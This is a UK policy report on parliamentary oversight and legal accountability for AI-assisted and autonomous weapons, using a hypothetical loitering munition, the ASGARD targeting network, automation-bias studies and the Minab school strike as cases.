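
### How quickly the facts go out of date

Time limits matter because civilians may move into the search area after launch. The figures below give the chance that at least one civilian vehicle arrives during the search, assuming that reconnaissance finds none at launch and that vehicles then arrive randomly and independently at a given average rate.

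| Average rate of arrival | Ten-minute search | Six-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten hours (empty steppe) | about 2% | about 45% |
| One every 30 minutes (farming district) | about 28% | more than 99.9% |

The munition would not attack every vehicle that arrived, since its classifier would correctly ignore most of them. But even over the steppe, the officer's belief that the area is clear is little better than a guess after six hours. Delays before launch add to the uncertainty. If the reconnaissance pictures are already an hour old at launch, a ten-minute search relies on the assumption that the area has stayed clear for 70 minutes.

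### What a commander must know

The government has accepted that the person launching an autonomous weapon must understand it. Its *UK Intervention*, a statement to the UN talks, says that operators and commanders must be able to understand a weapon's operating parameters and follow the rules of engagement when using it. It also says that accountability rests with trained operators, commanders at every level and the specialists who advise them.

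For the loitering munition, a commander would need answers to at least these questions before launch:

- How often does this version of the classifier mistake local civilian vehicles for tanks, in today's weather?
- How many civilian vehicles are in the area, and when did someone last check?
- Can anyone recall the munition, and how long does that take?
- What will it do if it loses its radio link or satellite navigation?

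An average error rate is not enough, because all copies of the munition run the same software and are likely to make the same mistakes. If one munition mistakes a certain kind of grain truck for a tank, the next nine may well do the same, whereas one of ten human gunners might notice that something is wrong.

The Ministry of Defence's existing methods could answer the question about civilians, at least in a small war. Its *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026) summarises an independent consultant's review of how British forces avoid harming civilians. It describes continuous surveillance, study of people's daily routines, cautious estimates of collateral damage and compulsory involvement of legal and policy advisers. The consultant found these measures robust, but people inside defence doubted that forces could sustain them in large, fast-moving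 combat, which is where the Army would most want a munition that finds tanks by itself.

The review also found that the MOD has no central register of civilian harm or of allegations of it. A commander who asks how often a munition hit the wrong vehicle on earlier operations might therefore get only the supplier's test results.

The ability to recall a weapon after launch is valuable but easy to overrate. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that people must be able to override autonomous weapons and that a kill switch is crucial. But Taddeo also accepted that nobody can intervene with some weapons after launch, even if they discover that an enemy has tampered with them.

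If the munition is set to crash harmlessly whenever it loses its link to the commander, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it is set to carry on, the commander cannot count on recalling it, because the link may fail when it is most needed. The Army could set it to carry on over a battlefield without civilians and abandon the attack elsewhere. Whatever the setting, the commander has to know it before launch and plan as though the link will fail.

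One way to test whether the commander is really deciding is to ask whether any realistic answer to these questions would lead them to refuse. If the unit would launch regardless of what the reconnaissance found, the commander's approval adds very little.

### Do mines and torpedoes settle the matter?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that armed forces have long used weapons that find their own targets. An anti-vehicle mine destroys any heavy vehicle that drives over it, and a homing torpedo searches for a submarine by sound. At the Lords committee, the former defence minister Lord Hamilton asked Verity Coyle, a campaigner from Amnesty International, whether she would scrap Phalanx, which defends ships against missiles. She first replied that missile defences already operate under international humanitarian law, but then said they should be banned if they target humans.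 Such a ban could stop a ship from using Phalanx against a crewed aircraft that was attacking it.

These examples show that the law has never required a person to pick out every target. They also make it hard to argue that all autonomous weapons are unacceptable unless one is willing to give up some useful defences.

The torpedo and Phalanx are less useful for defending the loitering munition. A torpedo hunting a submerged submarine is unlikely to encounter a civilian one, and Phalanx also operates where few civilian objects resemble its targets. The same is true of a loitering munition flying over empty steppe, but not of one flying over a farming district.

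Mines are a closer comparison, because they may wait for weeks and cannot tell a tank from a loaded lorry. States have made special rules to address that danger. The Hague Convention of 1907 required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. Later rules require forces to record minefields and, in many cases, to mark or fence them. Forces cannot fence off two square kilometres of sky, so they have to rely more on limits on time and area.

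Coyle proposed limits of this kind to the Lords committee. Amnesty would ban weapons whose target profile or operating area is too broad, or whose running time is too long, for people to predict the result. It would still allow some missile defences, subject to regular testing. The history of mines supports that approach more than it supports letting each commander set the limits.

### ASGARD and the Digital Targeting Web

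British forces already use software to select possible targets for a person to consider. ASGARD is a British Army system that links sensors, headquarters and weapons so that soldiers can find and strike targets faster and at longer range. The Army tested a prototype in Estonia in May 2025 and reported better precision and much faster decisions.

*British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan, 2025) describes Asgard's sequence as "sense-identify-weapon-decide-effect". AI helps to identify targets from sources such as drones and radar, ranks them by priority, and suggests a weapon for each. A person decides only after that. An officer can reject the top suggestion, but may never learn of a better option that the software ranked far lower or missed.

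ASGARD will be part of the Digital Targeting Web, along with the Navy's Maritime Fighting Web and the RAF's NEXUS, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Army Technology's *Next UK ASGARD iteration test due to take place in Q2 2026* reports that the web should be running by 2027 at a cost of £1 billion. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the £1.8 billion in June's investment plan as additional, and reports that hundreds of soldiers used the web in an exercise in May.

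Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the MOD gave 26 companies four-year contracts to develop decision-support software for ASGARD. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting would inevitably kill more civilians, but it might not, because good software could also spot a school that a tired officer had missed. The effect on civilians depends on whether the Army uses the time it saves to check targets or to attack more of them.

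A person currently approves each ASGARD attack. But *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes a report in The i Paper that the system can technically run without human oversight. Insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed.

ASGARD has worked with one-way attack drones. If someone removed the approval step, the network and the drones together would be an autonomous weapon, even if each drone only flew to coordinates it had received. Removing the step might need no new equipment, so the rules of engagement should state who can authorise it. That person ought to be a minister, because the change would remove people from decisions on individual attacks across a whole force.

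### How much do people defer to machines?

A person can approve a recommendation without exercising judgement. War on the Rocks cites reports from Gaza in which Israeli officers described spending about 20 seconds reviewing a target that an algorithm had identified. Israel denies the wider allegations about its use of AI targeting.

A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a simplified version of this problem. Participants briefly saw pictures of targets labelled as enemies or allies. They then saw one picture without its label, decided whether it showed an enemy or an ally, and heard a robot's opinion before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random, but when it contradicted their decision, participants changed their minds in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. They were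 not trained drone crews and nobody was in danger, so soldiers might behave differently. Still, it is worrying that random advice had so much influence.

Training may not stop people from relying too much on automated advice. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed written cases with help from a chatbot. Those who received correct advice scored about 85% on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%. The trial was small and concerned medicine, but doctors, like targeting officers, are experts checking advice that is usually right.

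An officer should often defer to the software if it is better than the officer at telling tanks from trucks. This becomes a problem when the commander counts the officer as a separate safeguard, but the officer assumes that the software has already done the checking.

The earlier example of 10 tanks and 490 trucks shows how much this matters. The classifier would produce an average of 9.5 correct recommendations and 9.8 wrong ones. Assume that a person reviews each of them, always approves the real tanks, and rejects some share of the trucks:

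| Share of wrong recommendations the person rejects | Trucks approved for attack | Share of approved targets that are tanks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | about 91% |
| 50% | 4.9 | about 66% |
| 20% | 7.8 | about 55% |

An organisation chart would show a human in the loop in all three rows. To find out which row describes its own staff, the Army could put known false targets into exercises and count how many the staff approve. It could also ask officers to record their own view of a picture before they see the software's answer. Both checks would slow down a system that the Army is buying for its speed.

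*Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an opinion piece for the British AI security laboratory LASR, argues that human oversight cannot always keep pace with these systems and is not enough alone. It also recommends testing the software under realistic stress. The experiments support that advice, though better software could make people even less likely to question it.

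### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, an American strike hit a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek's November account, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the strike killed about 120 children, and that Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

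The cause is still in dispute. War on the Rocks describes an allegation that the strike relied on out-of-date data, and reports that an algorithm identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error. Newsweek says press reports citing US officials also blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

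Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. War on the Rocks reports that a UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime.

If the reports about old data are right, people approved the school as a target, and the weapon did not choose it. They may have been looking at a record that had been accurate years earlier. More than 1,000 targets in a day averages at least one about every 86 seconds. Each target would have received more time than that because many teams would have been working at once, but a headquarters working at that rate has little chance to investigate a record that looks normal.

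British forces could guard against this with a time limit like the one Fallon described. Every entry in the Digital Targeting Web could record when someone last confirmed what the building was, and the software could block any recommendation to strike the building once that date was too old. An officer would then have to order a new check, which is harder to skip than an on-screen warning.

Britain also has to consider what its allies do from British bases. On 1 March, the day after the Minab strike, the Prime Minister announced that the United States could use them for limited defensive attacks on Iranian missile facilities. An MP asked whether Britain could approve or refuse individual targets. In a written answer, *Iran* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), Al Carns described the agreement's purpose but declined to give operational details, so Parliament did not learn whether a British minister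 could have stopped a strike.

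## How do ministers answer to Parliament for weapons, and what can Parliament see?

Ministers must explain to Parliament what the MOD does, correct any inaccurate information they have given Parliament, and offer to resign if they knowingly misled it. Parliament can question them about any weapon, but it does not approve individual weapons, and ministers can refuse to answer on grounds of national security. MPs would probably learn that Britain was buying the fictional loitering munition, but they would be unlikely to learn how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

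### What a minister owes Parliament

Both Houses set out ministers' duties to Parliament in resolutions of March 1997, and Prime Ministers repeat them in the Ministerial Code. Ministers must account for their departments' policies, decisions and actions, give truthful information, and correct honest errors at the earliest opportunity. They may withhold information only when disclosing it would be against the public interest, but they usually decide that themselves.

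Nick Harvey corrected an honest error when he apologised for wrongly telling MPs that a weapon review had taken place. Ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are supposed to offer the Prime Minister their resignation.

The rules are looser when officials make the mistake. In 1954, after a scandal over farmland at Crichel Down, the Home Secretary told MPs that a minister must defend officials who follow instructions. A minister need not defend something an official did wrongly and without the minister's knowledge, but must still explain it to Parliament. A Defence Secretary who had never heard of an update to the munition's software would have to account for it, but might reasonably stay in office.

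Whether a minister loses office depends largely on politics. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned. The Defence Secretary, John Nott, also offered to resign, but Margaret Thatcher kept him.

By convention, ministers do not see the papers of a previous government of another party. If such a government had approved the munition, the Defence Secretary would depend on officials to explain why.

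### The official who answers in person

Officials usually speak to committees on behalf of ministers, but the Permanent Secretary, as Accounting Officer, answers personally for the MOD's spending. At a Public Accounts Committee hearing on the equipment plan and military aid to Ukraine, MPs questioned the then Permanent Secretary alongside the Chief of the Defence Staff and the acting National Armaments Director. The head of the National Audit Office, whose reports the committee was examining, also attended.

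If MPs asked at such a hearing whether a machine should choose targets at all, the Permanent Secretary could properly reply that this was a question for ministers.

### Questions, and what ministers leave out

Any MP or peer can put questions to the MOD. In November 2021 three peers asked Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, whether Britain would let machines kill without human involvement. According to Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons*, she told them that British forces did not use lethal force without "context-appropriate human involvement", but did not rule out using it without such involvement in future. The MOD did not publish its policy on what that phrase meant until June 2022, so the peers had little means of judging what she had promised.

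Ministers can also say that it is too early to answer. In 2025 the Liberal Democrat MP Edward Morello asked how much the MOD was spending on developing uncrewed ground vehicles. Ward reports in *UK military to deploy AI-driven drones and robots in battlefield role* that Luke Pollard declined to give details because the programmes were still in their concept phase. Officials may not have had a reliable figure, and publishing a budget can weaken their position with suppliers. But Parliament's views could most easily change a design during the concept phase.

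Procurement records sometimes reveal more than ministers do. Computer Weekly learned from a contract notice, spotted by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which 26 companies would work on ASGARD, the Army's targeting network.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives everyone a right to ask for documents, but the MOD can withhold confidential legal advice and anything whose release is likely to harm defence or the armed forces' effectiveness. In both cases it must weigh the public interest in disclosure, but information about the special forces is exempt outright.

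### What the committees can examine

The House of Commons Defence Committee examines the MOD's policy, spending and administration. It can take evidence in public or private, but it cannot by itself force a minister to attend or hand over a document.

The House of Commons as a whole has more power. In November 2018 it demanded the government's full legal advice on leaving the European Union. Ministers withheld the advice, the House found them in contempt in December, and they published it the next day. MPs could in principle demand the munition's legal review in the same way, but a government with a secure majority would normally defeat the motion.

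The House of Commons Defence Committee's main work on military AI was an inquiry into capacity and expertise, which began in December 2023. The committee published the *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* in April 2025. It does not appear to have held a separate inquiry into autonomous weapons since then.

The committee has also had less information to work with. In January 2026 its chair and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee complained to the Permanent Secretary about a decade of declining transparency, according to Beyond the Vote's *Joint letter from Defence and PAC Chairs to Ministry of Defence* (2026). The annual Major Projects Report had ended in 2015, and the MOD had not updated its Equipment Plan since December 2023. The Defence Investment Plan, finally published in June, filled part of that gap.

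The Public Accounts Committee, which works from the National Audit Office's reports, can be very effective once a weapon is in trouble. In June 2026 the committee's *Drift at the MoD* reported that 33 soldiers had suffered symptoms after operating the Ajax armoured vehicle. The MOD said Ajax was safe if crews operated and maintained it correctly, including maintenance checks at every stop. The committee thought this unrealistic in combat.

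It could usefully ask the same about the loitering munition, whose safety might depend on a commander counting trucks before every launch. But the law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of government policy. So it could investigate whether the munition worked well enough for its price, but not whether Britain should have it.

The Intelligence and Security Committee has access to secret material. The Prime Minister nominates its nine members from both Houses, and Parliament appoints them. The committee oversees the intelligence agencies and some intelligence work in the MOD, mostly after an operation has ended. Ministers can withhold sensitive papers from it, as they did over the strike on Reyaad Khan. The committee might examine the intelligence behind a strike, but a classifier's test results would normally fall outside its remit.

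### Votes on war, money and military law

Since the 2003 vote on invading Iraq, governments have generally accepted that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate military action before they commit troops, except in an emergency. In August 2013 MPs voted 285 to 272 against action in Syria, and David Cameron dropped the plan, although the law did not require him to. Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 without a prior vote, and MPs learned about the 2025 strike in Yemen the day after it happened.

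The convention suits a large deployment that takes weeks to prepare, but is less useful for a quick strike. It is also unclear whether launching uncrewed weapons from a distance counts as committing troops. When MPs do vote, they decide whether to fight and leave the choice of weapons to ministers and commanders.

Parliament approves the MOD's money in very large blocks. Each year the Commons also sets the maximum number of people in the Navy, Army and Air Force, a practice that survives from centuries of worry about kings with private armies. It doesn't limit the number of weapons, so the Army could replace a thousand gunners with ten thousand loitering munitions and be further below its personnel limit.

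The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids a peacetime army without Parliament's consent, so Parliament passes an Armed Forces Act about every five years to renew the law on military discipline and service courts. The 2021 Act allows that law to continue only until the end of 2026, so a new Act is needed by then. MPs can use these bills to propose rules on autonomous weapons, but passing a bill does not approve any weapon.

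The government can choose to hold a Commons vote on a weapon. In July 2016 MPs voted by 472 to 117 to replace the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. A minister could ask for a similar vote before Britain first fields a munition that finds its own targets on land.

### The Lords inquiry

A temporary House of Lords committee carried out the fullest parliamentary examination of autonomous weapons. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had suggested the committee, and Lord Lisvane, formerly the most senior official of the House of Commons, chaired it. Its members included a former Defence Secretary, Lord Browne, and a former Chief of the Defence Staff, Lord Houghton. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), and visited the headquarters that runs British operations overseas.

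At the first evidence session, in March 2023, three experts on international humanitarian law urged the committee to look beyond autonomous weapons to AI used elsewhere in targeting. Army Technology's *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage* reports that Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, said machines could not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so relying on them to do it would be unlawful. Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross said this kind of reasoning "can't be outsourced".

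The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023, with 36 conclusions and recommendations. It accepted that AI could make weapons faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties. But it concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible", and that the MOD was less open to challenge than it claimed.

A House of Lords committee wanted the government to win democratic endorsement for autonomous weapons and to give Parliament a greater role in decisions about them, according to the Lords' *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The committee said this required parliamentary time, enough information for select committees, and yearly figures for military spending on AI. It accepted that some material had to stay secret, but pointed out that Parliament already had ways to handle such material and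 said ministers should not use secrecy to "sidestep accountability". It did not propose that Parliament should approve each weapon.

### The government's reply

The UK Government responded in February 2024. Its main answers were:

| The committee wanted | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| A working definition of autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Yearly figures for spending on military AI | Too hard to separate from wider programmes, but the MOD would look for a better estimate |
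| Time and information for Parliament | Agreed in principle, with secret matters going through "appropriate mechanisms" |
| Engagement with the public | The MOD would use expert panels, events and research, as it does not usually consult the public at large |
| A more open ethics panel with a wider remit | Agreed to publish minutes, membership and terms of reference, but considered the remit wide enough |
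| Human control at every stage | Agreed, through context-appropriate human involvement |
| Operators who understand a weapon's limits and can override it | Agreed, and would explore licensing operators |
| Proof to Parliament that legal reviews work, with thresholds for repeating them | Described the process but set no threshold |
| A swift international agreement | Existing law was effective, and UN talks should continue |
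| A ban on AI in nuclear command and control | Promised human political control of nuclear weapons, but no ban |
| An independent committee to overhaul AI procurement | Would consider bringing in outside experts, possibly as an independent body |
| Standards for testing autonomous weapons | Would review and update existing standards where necessary |
| Better data and protection against interference | Work was already under way |
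| Enough specialist staff, with higher pay if necessary | Would explore more flexible allowances and exchanges with industry |

The government agreed most readily with recommendations that matched its existing plans. It argued that "proceed with caution" already described its approach. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* reports that critics complained the reply merely confirmed the government's existing course.

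The government compared working out how much the MOD spends on AI to working out how much of a smartphone's price pays for its AI. The comparison is fair for a single total, which would depend on arbitrary choices, but the department could list its AI weapons projects with the full cost of each.

The answer on secret programmes is weaker because the government did not name the "appropriate mechanisms". It gave the Lords committee private briefings during the inquiry, but the committee's work ended with its report.

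### Caution or speed

Peers debated the report on 19 April 2024. Lord Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers", saying it had accepted the importance of parliamentary accountability but had not shown how that accountability would work (Hansard, 2024). He wanted Parliament to consider autonomous weapons before problems arose, with enough information to hold ministers to account.

Lord Browne and Lord Holmes pressed for a definition, and Lord Holmes also wanted legislation. He cited the Warnock inquiry into human fertilisation as proof that Britain could regulate an alarming technology and win public confidence. Lord Mitchell said he had pushed for a formal way to keep the report up to date, and that the government had ignored the request.

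Others were more worried about delay. Houghton, who declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI, asked the minister not to let undue caution hold back progress. Lord Stevens wanted Parliament to tolerate more risk in trials and opposed publishing annual AI spending, which he thought impossible to separate from other spending. The Earl of Erroll said that weapons needed scrutiny and human control, but Parliament would be too slow to keep up with AI.

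Erroll's objection applies to asking Parliament to approve every software update, but not to a vote on the first weapon of a new kind or an annual check on how the MOD approves updates.

Earl Attlee argued both for and against fully autonomous drones in one speech. He imagined an enemy battalion whose vehicles stood in neat rows while the crews sat around campfires some distance away. An officer who had read the intelligence would see that they had given up, but a drone might attack. But he thought a country fighting for survival would have to use fully autonomous drones if jamming made other drones useless.

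Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour in opposition, asked what new processes would ensure human accountability if some weapons became fully autonomous. The Earl of Minto, replying for the government, promised to publish governance and reporting arrangements that year, but described no process specifically for such weapons. He said the MOD had spent £115 million on AI research over three years, and put other AI activity at about £400 million. The debate ended without a vote, and Labour came to power less than three months later.

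### Promises and publications

The MOD has kept several of its promises. By the time of the debate, it had published the minutes of the ethics panel's first six meetings, and it has continued to publish minutes since. The MOD's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record a suggestion that the department publish case studies showing who, besides the RAISOs, makes decisions about AI. Such case studies would help Parliament more than another statement of principles.

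JSP 936, the MOD's AI policy, was due in early 2024 and appeared that November. In October 2025 the MOD published its summary of the RAISOs' statements. It presents the summary as part of its commitment to transparency, but also as a high-level snapshot of "some of" its work. MPs can use the summary to ask about staff shortages, but not about any particular weapon.

The Defence Investment Plan gives a planned total for spending on "AI and autonomy", which Parliament did not have in 2023. However, that total is a four-year forecast, and the committee had requested an annual record of spending. The MOD does not seem to have created a way for a committee to examine secret autonomous weapons.

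Ministers' answers to MPs in 2025 and 2026, including Pollard's on legal compliance and human responsibility, have mostly restated policy. Al Carns talked about taking people out of the loop in a newspaper interview rather than in Parliament. The Ministerial Code asks ministers to announce important policies to Parliament first. Carns probably did not break that rule, because existing policy already allowed what he described.

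Parliament has also been pressing for speed. In November 2026 the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Government must move at pace to be ready for military action* called for faster procurement and more willingness to take risks with new technology. The committee wants the MOD to report annually on whether it meets its procurement targets. If the MOD has to give Parliament figures on procurement speed but none on how often weapons hit the wrong target, it will have more reason to improve speed than to reduce those errors.

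### Does assuring ministers assure Parliament?

Ministers often answer questions about a weapon by describing the MOD's internal checks. Anews' *UK minister* (2023) records James Cartlidge telling MPs in 2023 that a "robust framework" of legal, safety and compliance rules governed every British weapon, whatever its technology. The reasoning is that specialists assure senior officials, who assure ministers, who can then assure Parliament.

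This makes some sense because few MPs could assess a classifier's test results, and a minister who gives Parliament an assurance has a political reason to make sure it is true. But the minister can only pass on what officials report, and a summary of many projects can easily leave out the one that matters. A minister can therefore give MPs a false assurance in good faith, as Harvey did.

Parliament can learn from outside audits about problems that the MOD's own assurance might not reveal. The MOD's Accounting Officer signed the 2024-25 accounts, but the National Audit Office gave two qualified opinions, meaning that it could not fully endorse them. The Public Accounts Committee reported that the MOD had failed to keep proper records to support more than £6 billion of assets.

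No outside auditor reports to Parliament on the RAISOs' statements in the same way. The MOD says auditable evidence supports these statements, so it could let security-cleared auditors examine a random sample. Suppose it had 50 AI weapons projects and five had seriously flawed risk assessments. Auditors who examined ten projects at random would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five, or about 93% if they examined 20. The auditors would not need to publish anything about how a weapon worked.

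### What MPs could learn about one munition

Suppose the Army buys the loitering munition and later uses it against enemy tanks. On present practice, MPs could expect to learn roughly this:

| Question | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|
| Does Britain have it, and what did it cost? | Probably, from spending plans or contract notices | Probably |
| Can it select its own targets? | Only if a minister or the supplier discloses it | More likely, if a strike attracts attention |
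| Have lawyers reviewed it? | A minister might confirm that they have, but not what they found | The same |
| What was its ethical risk rating, and who approved it? | Unlikely, as the MOD does not routinely publish either | Possibly, if an inquiry publishes them |
| How often does it choose the wrong target? | Almost certainly not | Only if the Army finds out and ministers disclose it |
| Who may order a launch? | Not from the published rules | A minister might explain, as Michael Fallon partly did over Reyaad Khan |

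MPs would know least about the weapon when they could most easily influence its design. Even after a strike, ministers could tell Parliament only what the Army had found out. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the MOD for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, a minister could truthfully say that the department knew of no civilian deaths, and Parliament could not tell whether there had been none or nobody had checked.

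### Secrecy and scrutiny in private

The MOD has good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy that learned the classifier's weaknesses could exploit them, and publishing the conditions for a launch could help an enemy predict where the Army would not use the munition. Allies may share test data only if Britain protects it.

But secrecy can last longer than the reason for it. In 2023 the MOD discovered that it had leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. A court order then prevented anyone from revealing the leak, or the order itself, until July 2025. The government feared Taliban reprisals, a serious reason for secrecy, but a later review concluded that the leak was unlikely to have greatly increased the danger to those on the list. While the order was in force, most MPs did not know about a resettlement scheme costing hundreds of millions of pounds.

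A committee with access to secret papers could test such judgements while they still mattered. The Public Accounts Committee's *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024) called for such a committee to cover sensitive spending outside the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit, including nuclear weapons and the special forces. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that planned investment in the special forces alone was £1.1 billion over ten years.

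In June 2026 the government agreed to a narrower version, for nuclear spending only. According to a ministerial letter published by UK Parliament, the Prime Minister would appoint the committee's members, who would meet only in private. They would send their findings to the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary, and publish only an annual summary of their work, agreed with the government. In September the MOD was still working with Parliament to set up the committee, according to *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending places much public money* (Allison, 2026).

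A similar committee for autonomous weapons could read the legal reviews, risk ratings and test results before the Army used a weapon. It would need more freedom than the nuclear committee, because under the same restrictions it could tell only the responsible ministers if it found that the munition attacked too many farm vehicles. Other MPs might then wrongly assume that the committee was satisfied. It should at least be able to publish how many weapons it had examined, whether the MOD had given it every paper it requested, and whether ministers had rejected its advice.

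The United States has a simpler requirement. A law passed in December 2024 obliges the Defense Secretary to report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Britain could do something similar without a new committee if the MOD sent the Defence Committee a confidential list of every weapon it had approved to select its own targets. To decide which weapons belonged on the list, the MOD would have to adopt the working definition it has refused to give Parliament.

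## Who would answer if an autonomous weapon killed civilians by mistake?

The British state would be responsible if the attack broke international law. The service police would probably start by questioning the officer who approved the launch. A criminal conviction for an honest mistake is unlikely, because war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. Negligence is easier to prove, but the main military offence for it applies only to service personnel and carries at most two years in prison. The victims' families could sue the MOD, though they would face several legal barriers.

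### The bus

Suppose an Army major, acting within delegated authority, approves the launch of a loitering munition to search two square kilometres for tanks. Its classifier labels a bus as a tank, and the munition dives at the bus and kills 11 passengers. Nobody in the Army meant to hurt them, and nobody saw the bus before the munition hit it.

Many people contributed to the attack, including the major, the team that released the software, the supplier's testers and the official who accepted the risk. Which of them could end up in court depends on why the classifier was wrong and what each knew.

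### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The International Criminal Court Act 2001 makes war crimes an offence in English law, including those that British nationals, residents or service members commit abroad. It takes its list of crimes from the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A prosecutor might accuse the major of intentionally directing an attack at civilians or, in a war between states, of launching an attack knowing it would cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

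The accused must have acted with intent and knowledge, unless the definition of the crime sets a different requirement. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have wanted it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The major wanted to destroy a tank and did not know that the munition would hit a bus, so is probably not guilty of either crime.

Knowing that an autonomous weapon might hit a civilian is not enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute's general rule. English law calls people reckless if they see a risk and unreasonably take it. The Case Matrix Network, a legal research service, explains that the Statute's general rule covers neither recklessness nor gross negligence, although trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for killings. A British prosecutor might try to use the tribunal's approach under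 an older law, the Geneva Conventions Act 1957, which covers "wilful" attacks on civilians. That argument appears to be untested in British courts.

Command responsibility, a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes, has a lower threshold. A military commander is liable if they should have known that forces under their control were committing offences and they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent or report them. But a subordinate must have committed an offence, and software cannot commit one, so the major's colonel would not be liable for the classifier's mistake. The colonel could be liable if the major had deliberately sent munitions at civilian traffic and the colonel should have known. For superiors outside the military chain, such as officials, the prosecution must show that they knew of the offences or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

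Only the Attorney General can bring or permit a prosecution for war crimes. The Attorney General is also the government's chief legal adviser and may have advised on the campaign in which the bus was hit.

Other offences require less. A court martial could try the major for gross negligence manslaughter, because the Armed Forces Act 2006 applies English criminal law to service personnel wherever they serve. The Act also has its own offences of neglect of duty and misconduct.

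| Offence | State of mind | Maximum sentence | Who can commit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | Usually intent and knowledge | Life if it involves murder, otherwise 30 years | UK nationals and residents, and people under UK service jurisdiction |
| Gross negligence manslaughter | Exceptionally bad negligence, with a serious and obvious risk of death | Life | Service personnel, and British civilians in most cases |
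| Negligent performance of a duty | Negligence | Two years | Service personnel |
| Making a false official record | Knowing that it is false | Two years | Service personnel |

Manslaughter seems the most obvious charge for a fatal mistake. It requires a duty of care to the victim, which English courts have been reluctant to find in battle. A prosecution would also become less likely after five years, when the Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 makes it exceptional to prosecute service personnel for most offences on operations abroad. That rule covers manslaughter but not war crimes.

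The military offences could change under a 2026 bill that, according to the *Armed Forces Bill 26 Memo*, would renew the 2006 Act and reform parts of the service justice system.

### The commander sent it somewhere untested

Suppose the Army had tested the munition only over open steppe, and the major launched a group of these munitions over a farming district with 10 tanks and 490 civilian vehicles. At the error rates used earlier for trucks, about half of the attacks would hit civilian vehicles.

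To prove that the major committed a war crime by causing excessive harm, the prosecution would have to show that the major knew roughly what would happen and that the expected deaths were clearly excessive compared with destroying nine or ten tanks. Even a major who admitted knowing the figures might be acquitted on the second point if the tanks were about to break through and surround a brigade. If the major knew that the classifier could not tell buses from tanks at all, a court might infer an intention to attack whatever was there, including civilians.

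Negligent performance of a duty would be much easier to prove. The prosecution would have to show that a competent officer would not have launched. It would need the launch order, the major's training record and the munition's operating instructions. The outcome could depend on how the instructions were worded, because a numerical limit on trucks would be harder to dispute than a vague warning about populated areas.

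Failing to take feasible precautions could also break international humanitarian law (IHL) without being a crime. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law warns against confusing a commander's duties under IHL with the narrower list of crimes that the International Criminal Court can try. Britain could be responsible for an unlawful attack even if the major committed no war crime.

### An update made the classifier worse

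In another version of the case, the major follows every instruction, but the software has changed and nobody has told the major. The retrained classifier mislabels 4% of civilian vehicles as tanks, up from 2% in the previous version.

The major then has a good defence, and investigators would turn to whoever released the update. If an Army officer released it without the tests that the MOD's AI policy requires, a court martial could convict the officer of negligent performance. That offence would not normally apply to a civil servant or one of the supplier's engineers. English courts can try British citizens for manslaughter committed abroad, but the prosecution would have to prove that an engineer in Bristol owed a duty of care to bus passengers in another country, and that the risk of death was obvious at the time.

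It would also have to prove that the update made the difference. Suppose the new version makes all the old version's mistakes and an equal number of new ones. If investigators know only that the munition hit a bus, there is a 50% chance that the old version would have hit it too. A claimant in a civil court has to show a probability of more than 50%, and a criminal court requires far more.

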